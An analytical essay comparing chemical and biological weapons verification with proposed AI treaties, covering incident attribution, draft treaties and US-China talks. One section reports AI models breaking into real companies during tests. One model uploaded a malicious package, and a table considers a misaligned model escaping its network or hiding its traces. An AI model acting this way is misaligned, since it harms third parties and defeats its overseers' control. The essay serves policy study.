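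The team has blamed more than one side. It found that Islamic State had fired mustard gas at the town of Marea in 2015, according to Arab News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Daesh for 2015 Syria attack*. This has not persuaded Russia, whose delegate told the Security Council in June 2026 that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to the UN Office at Geneva (2026). In a letter quoted by al-bab, Russia predicted that British experts would destroy evidence in Syria and fabricate more. The team's findings mattered because they persuaded enough other members to vote for a penalty.

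The team's main weaknesses are speed and scope. In January 2026 the OPCW published the team's report on an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, more than nine years earlier (OPCW, 2026). The team can investigate only in Syria. Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation when the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. If another member asks, however, the 2018 decision lets OPCW staff help it identify attackers on its territory.

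### What an accuser can do under the BWC

Article V of the BWC commits members to consult one another about problems, and any member can ask for a formal meeting of all members. Cuba called the first in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft. The meeting reached no firm conclusion. Article VI lets a member complain to the Security Council if the complaint includes evidence. The Council may order an investigation, but any permanent member can veto it. Outside the treaty, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of germ weapons, but not alleged possession.

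Russia used both articles in 2022. Soon after invading Ukraine, it claimed that the United States had been running a germ weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had openly spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 laboratories and health sites there, to secure dangerous germs and track disease. Russia produced lists of bacterial strains, an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes, and orders to destroy samples after the invasion began. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous germs in case the fighting released them, so the orders are at least as consistent with a precaution as with a cover-up.

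BWC members discussed the charges in Geneva that August and September without agreeing on an outcome. In October Russia filed the treaty's first Article VI complaint. It proposed a commission of Security Council members, which would have included diplomats from both the accusing and accused governments. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. UN officials said they knew of no such programme and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

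The charges were almost certainly false, but the BWC gave Ukraine no authoritative way to clear itself. It also left the United States voting against an investigation of laboratories that it said had done nothing wrong, and Russia could present that vote as a sign of guilt. Besides catching violations, inspectors protect states that comply by giving them a way to disprove false charges.

American accusations have gone wrong too. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described a yellow rain that fell from aircraft and made people sick, and an American laboratory had found fungal poisons on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The US government later attributed more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan to toxins and other chemical weapons. UN experts could not enter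 Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion.

Scientists then found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. Matthew Meselson, who later traced the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley argued that they were the droppings of wild honeybees. In Thailand in 1984, the two men stood under a shower of such droppings. British and American military laboratories tested many more samples and largely failed to confirm the poisons. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and a few researchers still think that some kind of chemical attack took place. The question probably can't be settled now, because nobody investigated the sites promptly. The OPCW (2017) noted in its first report on Ltamenah that "complete, direct, and immediate access" to a site gives investigators their best chance.

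American officials were right about the Sverdlovsk outbreak in the same years, though Meselson at first doubted that accusation too. The reputations of the accuser and the expert were not a good substitute for access to the sites.

### Why an alarm is not proof

A warning can be misleading even when the test behind it is fairly good. Suppose that 5% of states cheat, and that a test catches 80% of cheats but also wrongly flags 10% of honest states. Among 200 states, 10 cheat and the test flags 8 of them. It also flags 19 of the 190 honest ones. Then

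share of flagged states that are guilty = 8 ÷ (8 + 19) ≈ 30%

Seven in ten accusations based on this test alone would be wrong.

| Test | Cheats flagged | Honest states flagged | Flagged states that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 30% |
| Catches every cheat | 10 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 34% |
| Wrongly flags only 1% | 8 of 10 | About 2 of 190 | 81% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | About 6 of 10 | About 2 of 190 | 77% |

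Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few cheats. Adding a second test helps nearly as much, but only if its errors occur in different cases from the first test's. For example, an unusual but lawful vaccine plant that sets off a satellite alarm may well set off an alarm based on equipment purchases too.

Governments with different levels of suspicion will also draw different conclusions from the same alarm. It should raise a neutral government's estimate of the probability of cheating from 5% to 30%, and a distrustful rival's from 50% to 89%. Both governments would be reasoning correctly from their prior beliefs, so publishing the alarm would not bring them to agree. They would need evidence strong enough to outweigh the difference in those beliefs.

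### When a model breaks into a real company

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the Claude models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

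If one of the victims had been a Chinese electricity company, China's government would have had to choose between at least three explanations. The break-in could have been a testing accident. It could have been the work of a *misaligned* model, one that pursues its task in ways its developers did not want. Or the American government could have ordered it.

| Evidence | Test accident | Misaligned model | State order |
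|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Attack a simulated target | Do a task that did not require the break-in | Attack the real target |
| Network connection | Open by mistake | The model may have found its own way out | Open on purpose |
| Choice of target | Whatever the model could reach | Something useful for its task | Something useful to the government |
| Afterwards | The developer stops the test and warns the victim | The model may carry on or hide its traces | Operators keep their access or collect data |

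The victim can see the target and some of what happened afterwards. The developer holds the most informative evidence, which is the instructions and the network settings. A government that had ordered the attack could forge both, or even arrange a configuration error as cover.

An incident can also have more than one explanation. Anthropic's cases began with human error, but the company still judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic could work this out because it had the records, but an outsider with only the victim's logs would have found it very hard.

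Even identifying the model would not identify the attacker. Sarin carries traces of the process used to make it, which narrows the list of suspects because few states have such a process. But every copy of an open-weight model is the same, whether a Chinese ministry, an American contractor or a teenager is running it. For a closed model, the developer's account records could show who was using it, unless someone had stolen the weights or the login.

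### What each side could show the other

A developer could prove much about a test without publishing its model. If it sent hashes of its test records to a neutral body every day, it could later hand over the records of one test and show that it had not rewritten them after the break-in. Examiners could read the instructions, check the network settings and rerun the test on the developer's own servers, while the rest of the company's work stayed private. None of this would prove that the records were complete, because operators with a secret order could run the attack on a machine that sent no hashes.

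The victim could remove customers' data and then share the intruder's tools and the times it acted. Matching those times to the developer's records would be like matching the Su-22's flight to the impact at Ltamenah.

Secret intelligence is harder to share, because an intercepted order may reveal whose phone is being monitored. The OPCW put its detailed analysis of the Ltamenah sarin in a classified annex that all member states, including Syria, could read. In its report on a later attack at Douma, the attribution team identified four alleged perpetrators but withheld their names from the public, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. For AI, a spy agency would often do better to tell investigators where to look and let them gather their own evidence, so that other governments would not have to take the agency's word.

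### Who gains from a false charge

An accuser risks little when nobody can disprove the charge. Russia's claims about laboratories gave it another justification for a war it had already started, and forced its opponents to defend themselves in Geneva and New York. The CWC's Executive Council can consider charging a member for a challenge inspection that the member requested in bad faith, but the BWC has no such penalty.

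Accusations can also end a treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by their 1987 agreement on land-based missiles, but it did not publicly name the missile until 2017. Inspections under the agreement had stopped in 2001. Russia eventually displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister, but this could not show how far the missile had flown. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Its NATO allies supported the accusation, which was probably true, but no independent body had examined it.

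A government that regretted joining an AI ban could use a real test accident in the same way. It could describe the break-in as proof that its rival was building forbidden cyber agents, reject every explanation and start training. An honest government might also mistake the accident for cheating, particularly if it already thought there was an even chance that its rival was cheating. Such false alarms would also weaken honest states' reasons to comply, as in Avenhaus's version of the compliance condition.

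### The incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China have taken a small step towards handling such cases. In May they agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

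The United States and China left most details of the incident channel open. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

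A working channel could still have been useful in the 2026 cases. If an American official had called Beijing before the Chinese company noticed the intruder, the call would have been some evidence of an accident, since attackers seldom announce themselves. But the official would have had to know about the break-in first, and even New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports may be too slow. China's government could easily find the break-in sooner and call an American official who knows nothing about it. The channel therefore needs a domestic rule that companies report break-ins abroad within hours.

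Regular meetings would help as well. The Chinese and American armed forces already hold them about encounters between their ships and aircraft. At a meeting in Shanghai in November, they reviewed the past year's record under the agreed rules of behaviour, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a similar "habit of talking" about AI. Such a habit can fail in a crisis, as it did when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

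The channel is a form of consultation, closer to Article V of the BWC than to the OPCW's investigations. The American government seems to want to keep it that way. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### An independent team or talks between the parties

Talks between the two governments work well after an honest accident, because they can compare records within hours without either accusing the other in public. Talks are of little use if the accused government lies, as the Soviet Union did about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. An independent team can investigate without the accused state's help, and its findings can persuade countries that trust neither side.

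The credibility of an investigation depends heavily on who picks the investigators. In 1952 China, North Korea and the Soviet Union accused the United States of germ warfare in Korea, and a commission of sympathetic scientists led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham endorsed the charge. Soviet documents that became public in 1998 indicate that officials had fabricated evidence. The OPCW's team has a better claim to independence because it belongs to a permanent organisation, publishes its methods and has blamed both sides in Syria.

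An AI treaty would struggle to create such a team by vote, as the CWC's members did in 2018, because the United States and China would not let themselves be outvoted as Russia was. They might accept a narrower mandate if they agreed on it before an incident. The team would establish which model broke in, whose account it ran on and what instructions it had, and leave governments to judge who gave the order. The OPCW's investigators similarly named a brigade without establishing the chain of command.

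This would work for attacks, because the victim has logs. A secret training run has no victim, so accusations about training would still depend on inspectors getting access to the chips. The team would also need a deadline. The OPCW took three years over Ltamenah, but in Gan's example, a country that resumed training because of a false alarm could catch up with the leader in one year.

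## Draft AI treaties and governments' positions on them

One of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty would give the United States and China a veto over short-notice inspections. Scientists, campaigners and lawyers have published several other proposals since 2024. Most follow the CWC and call for independent checks. Governments have so far accepted measures that look much more like the BWC.

### A training ban run by two countries

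Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. Their November 2025 draft treaty has 15 articles, and MIRI's *Summary* outlines each one.

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the computation, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, could pause a run it found concerning. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. Some existing open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), used more computation than the upper limit would allow. People could keep using those models, so the best general models available would probably predate the treaty.

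Owners could keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside the monitored data centres. At the speeds assumed earlier for hidden training runs, 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²². Chip monitoring would therefore give the outright ban a fair safety margin but do little to enforce the approval rule for smaller runs, which would depend mostly on national law.

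Better algorithms would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after three years one chip could do more than 16 could at the start. They would therefore restrict research on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that greatly raise general ability or reduce the computation needed for it. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

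The draft starts with the United States and China because neither could maintain a pause alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously and could admit other members. The technical body could update the compute limits, subject to the council's veto, and in an emergency its head could change them alone for 30 days.

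MIRI names the source of each mechanism in the draft. The basic prohibition follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the gathering of chips into declared sites follows START, and the cameras and sensors follow the IAEA's nuclear inspections. The challenge inspections and the procedure for settling disputes come from the CWC. However, a CWC challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, whereas the draft's council would have to approve each one, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself.

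Permanent inspectors at declared sites would partly make up for this, and both countries would also run their own intelligence operations. But if American spies found a suspicious building in China, the United States would have evidence but no right to enter the building. Western governments were in the same position with Biopreparat.

The penalties go well beyond the CWC's. They start with sanctions and visa bans and extend, in an emergency or as a last resort, to cyber or military strikes on facilities that are building superintelligence. In the compliance condition, this raises S, the loss a state suffers if others catch it. Harsher penalties also mean that a mistake would do more harm. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. A data centre is at least as easy to misjudge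 from outside as that plant was.

A member would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, compared with three months under the BWC. During that year, the other members could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. But a government that was leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate.

### The same limits without the vetoes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the same compute limits but has a structure closer to the CWC's. Every member would have one vote in an annual conference. A 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, could approve a challenge inspection by a simple majority. This would make it much easier to start inspections, but much harder to persuade the US and Chinese governments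 to accept the treaty.

This version defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for. But it presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to prove the size of a training run. Under the CWC's general purpose criterion, by contrast, a chemical's intended use decides whether it is a weapon. States outside the treaty could not own chips that might be used to build superintelligence, a harsher version of the CWC's trade restrictions.

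In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cited the BWC, the CWC and the Montreal Protocol as precedents, but warned against concluding that a treaty to stop superintelligence would be normal. This assessment is fair, since most of the mechanisms have been tried somewhere, but no treaty has combined them to stop a technology that its leading members were racing to build.

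### When the limits would end

Scher and colleagues intend their ban to be temporary, unlike the BWC and the CWC, which have no end date because nobody expects the weapons they ban to become safe. Governments might lift the AI ban once researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and controls on misuse were strong. World leaders could also add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

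These conditions are open to dispute, and under a unanimity rule either government could keep the ban in place indefinitely by finding the evidence insufficient. Some researchers who surveyed existing agreements recommend a ban for a fixed period instead. A new organisation, set up at the start, would have until the end of the period to specify the conditions for developing AI safely. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. A fixed period would reassure governments that fear a permanent ban and give scientists time to learn what the conditions should be. But every government would also know when the ban was due to end and could prepare to resume the race then.

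### Red lines from Beijing and New York

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and issued the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They proposed that no AI system should act to gain undue power or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. They also proposed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about such abilities.

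These are mostly capability bans, and they quickly became dated. GPT-6 Astra, which took over the British test network, probably crosses the line on cyberattacks and is already on sale. The statement's enforcement proposals remain more relevant. Governments would register large training runs within their borders, and a country could sell AI abroad only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, rather than inspectors having to prove that they had. The CWC also uses trade to attract members, but it has never required chemical companies to prove that they were not making weapons.

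The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in New York in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested that by then a group of willing states, or the UN General Assembly, should at least have opened the way to treaty negotiations. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on such red lines.

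The campaign did produce some agreement on what to worry about. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that participants at each of six workshops in five countries identified the same six areas of concern, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. But people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to have similar concerns, so their agreement is weak evidence of what governments would sign.

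A milder proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would allow development above a compute threshold under strict supervision. Auditors would examine models, information security and company management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable.

### Whether restraint is in each country's interest

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in November 2026, the lawyers Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published the same month, they argue that states can limit frontier development and deployment in ways that others, including independent auditors, can verify. Their approach is closer to a verified ban like the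 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) than to a norm-only ban.

Their argument depends on how a government values winning the race. Suppose it scores joint restraint at 3, a race at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If it fears losing control of superintelligence, it might score racing alone at 2. Let q be its estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. On average, restraint is worth 3q and racing is worth

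2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

Restraint is the better choice for a government whenever q, the probability that its rival also holds back, is above 50%. Inspections that raise q past that point would be enough for an agreement. But if the government scores racing alone at 4, racing is worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than the 3q that restraint is worth. Reassurance about the rival would then not make restraint the better choice without a penalty for cheating.

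*The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a paper by Roussel and colleagues (2026), argues more carefully that self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence under specific conditions. That seems right. Whether Washington or Beijing meets those conditions depends on what their leaders believe, which game theory can't determine.

| Proposal | What it would ban or limit | Checks | Enforcement | Closest model |
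|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Chip register, resident inspectors, intelligence | Sanctions, in the last resort force | CWC and START, with vetoes |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Much the same | An agency that can inspect by majority vote | Much the same | CWC |
| IDAIS | Five dangerous capabilities | Registration and international audits | Loss of access to markets | CWC, including its trade rules |
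| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and capabilities, still to be chosen | An independent body like the IAEA | National licences and penalties | CWC and IAEA |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Unsupervised development above a compute threshold | Audits | Safety institutes can order a pause | CWC |
| Martin and Kelly | Unrestrained frontier development | Verification, reports and independent audits | Mainly each side's own interest | CWC |

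### Would Washington and Beijing ever sign?

Lewis argued in August 2026 that an agreement on AI requires the main powers to see the same danger, agree that they need to deal with it together, and keep the number of negotiators small. Lewis found the first two conditions unmet, because Russia's thinking was unclear and China seemed to believe it could manage the risks without pausing.

The first condition is now somewhat closer to being met. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay does not commit the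 Chinese government to anything. Neither government has offered to stop building more capable AI, so Lewis's second condition remains unmet.

Supporters of a treaty reply that political will can appear suddenly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become possible only in a crisis. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) points out that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. However, waiting for a crisis is a poor way to get a ban on superintelligence, because the ban has to take effect before the system exists. A smaller crisis may not lead to a ban either. When AI models broke into real companies in 2026, the United States and China responded with an incident channel.

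Scher and colleagues give another reason not to delay a treaty. Once a model can do most AI research itself, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new models, which would require far more intrusive checks. Their draft mainly covers training. AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a treaty negotiated in 2027 might need the controls on use that they hoped to avoid.

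Critics also disagree about which country a deal would favour. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any deal. NIPP, an American think tank, argues that China is behind in foundation models and hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. NIPP also calls counting and capping AI like a class of weapons a "category error". Lewis adds that in past talks on conventional arms China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. By contrast, Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and would have the United States threaten to restrict trade to bring China to an agreement.

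Both problems are real, and which is larger depends on where the limit is set. A limit that only American companies had reached would favor China, while a freeze on all new models would preserve the American lead for as long as the old models mattered. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit well below what both countries have already done. This would restrict new training equally in both, though they accept that it would give up the American lead. China would have an obvious reason to refuse a less even proposal from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, for some constraints on China's development and "modest" ones on American capabilities.

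Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust between the two governments. This is reasonable, since arms control has usually worked between rivals, but someone would still need to check that both sides had applied the brakes.

### Concentrated power and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that a government able to track every large group of chips, approve training runs and monitor researchers could abuse those powers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest that multilateral controls and narrow legal powers would limit abuse.

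The reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a distant danger. The safeguards would also be weakest where they matter most, since foreign inspectors could check China's chips but could hardly protect a Chinese researcher from the police. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which they expect would need less invasive monitoring but require states to give up some sovereignty. It would also concentrate much power in one organisation.

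The objection that a ban would sacrifice AI's benefits is harder to answer. *The Selfish Moratorium* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that a moratorium would delay innovation and give China a big advantage. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and allow specialised ones for medicine or driving. That would preserve much of today's value, but some patients would have to wait because only a more capable general model could help cure their diseases. A ban justifies these losses only if the danger is large, and Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

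### How "negotiate" became "elaborate" in Geneva

Governments have come closer to a binding AI rule on autonomous weapons than on any other subject. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 members decide by consensus.

Support for new rules was broad. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028* (2026). Halfway through the CCW's review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Over the next few days, the conference's draft text lost most of its content.

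| Date | Task proposed for the next round of talks |
|---|---|
| 14 October | Seven countries propose 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027 |
| 23 October | A Peruvian ambassador proposes 30 days and a draft protocol by 2028 |
| 19 November | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
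| 21 November, 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions disappear |

Løvold describes the October proposal by Austria, Brazil and five other countries in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), and the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but others describe the result in similar terms. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that members could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and the United States helped weaken the text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing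 to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that the United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", as the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). It keeps every major military power in the talks until 2028. But because the talks run by consensus, the majority repeatedly weakened its own text to win over one or two governments, and still ended without a commitment to binding rules. The BWC's members also decide by consensus.

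If all 98 states were CCW members, they made up more than three-quarters of the membership, well above the two-thirds majority that let the OPCW start naming those responsible for chemical attacks in 2018. A vote would probably have produced a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but Russia and the United States would probably not have signed it. The majority could now negotiate elsewhere, as the states that banned landmines did in 1997, but the result would be a norm-only ban that excluded the countries whose weapons worry them most. Even a protocol within the CCW would probably rely on trusting members to comply, since none of the five existing protocols provides for inspectors.

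### What London, Washington and Beijing will accept

Nine days after the Geneva decision, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) describes a planned "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote as president of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

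The G20 is a better size than the UN for negotiating an AI agreement. Lewis warns that each extra participant makes agreement harder, but expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to join the United States and China in negotiations, and all of them are in the G20. However, the G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations do not bind its members. Britain has also not yet set an example with a law of its own. Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections depend on national laws that make companies cooperate, so countries will have to pass similar laws for AI.

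The American government prefers direct talks with China to international institutions. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, described it as "aggressively dismissing" global AI governance and expected China's influence in international organisations to grow as a result. The American government has since accepted a dialogue, an incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, none of which includes inspection. China speaks more warmly of international cooperation and has accepted the same three arrangements.

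### Steps that could lead to inspections

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft all at once. It suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other about major training runs in advance, and test verification methods together before negotiating binding limits.

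| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Resembles | What would bring it closer to the CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in military decisions | US-China understanding | BWC | Records that the other side could examine |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with most details open | BWC consultations | A duty to report, and independent investigators |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Talks until 2028 | BWC at most | Inspection rights, which nobody has proposed in the mandate |
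| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Part of the proposed Manchester Compact | BWC yearly reports | Standard figures that inspectors could check |
| Independent checks | Part of the proposed Manchester Compact | Either, depending on who appoints the checkers | Inspectors whom companies and governments cannot dismiss |
| Notice of large training runs | Not agreed | CWC declarations | A chip register to compare them with |

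Reporting requirements do not automatically lead to inspections. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to submit yearly reports, and the convention still has no inspectors. Incident reports on AI usually give inspectors nothing to measure. Advance notice of training runs is a more promising start, because it includes a figure that someone could later check against the chips and electricity used.

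Joint trials would require even less of the two governments, which would not have to agree on what to ban. Each could open one commercial data centre to the other's engineers and let them try to match its chips to a register, much as chemical companies hosted trial inspections before the CWC. The Institute for Progress recommends using the American dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.
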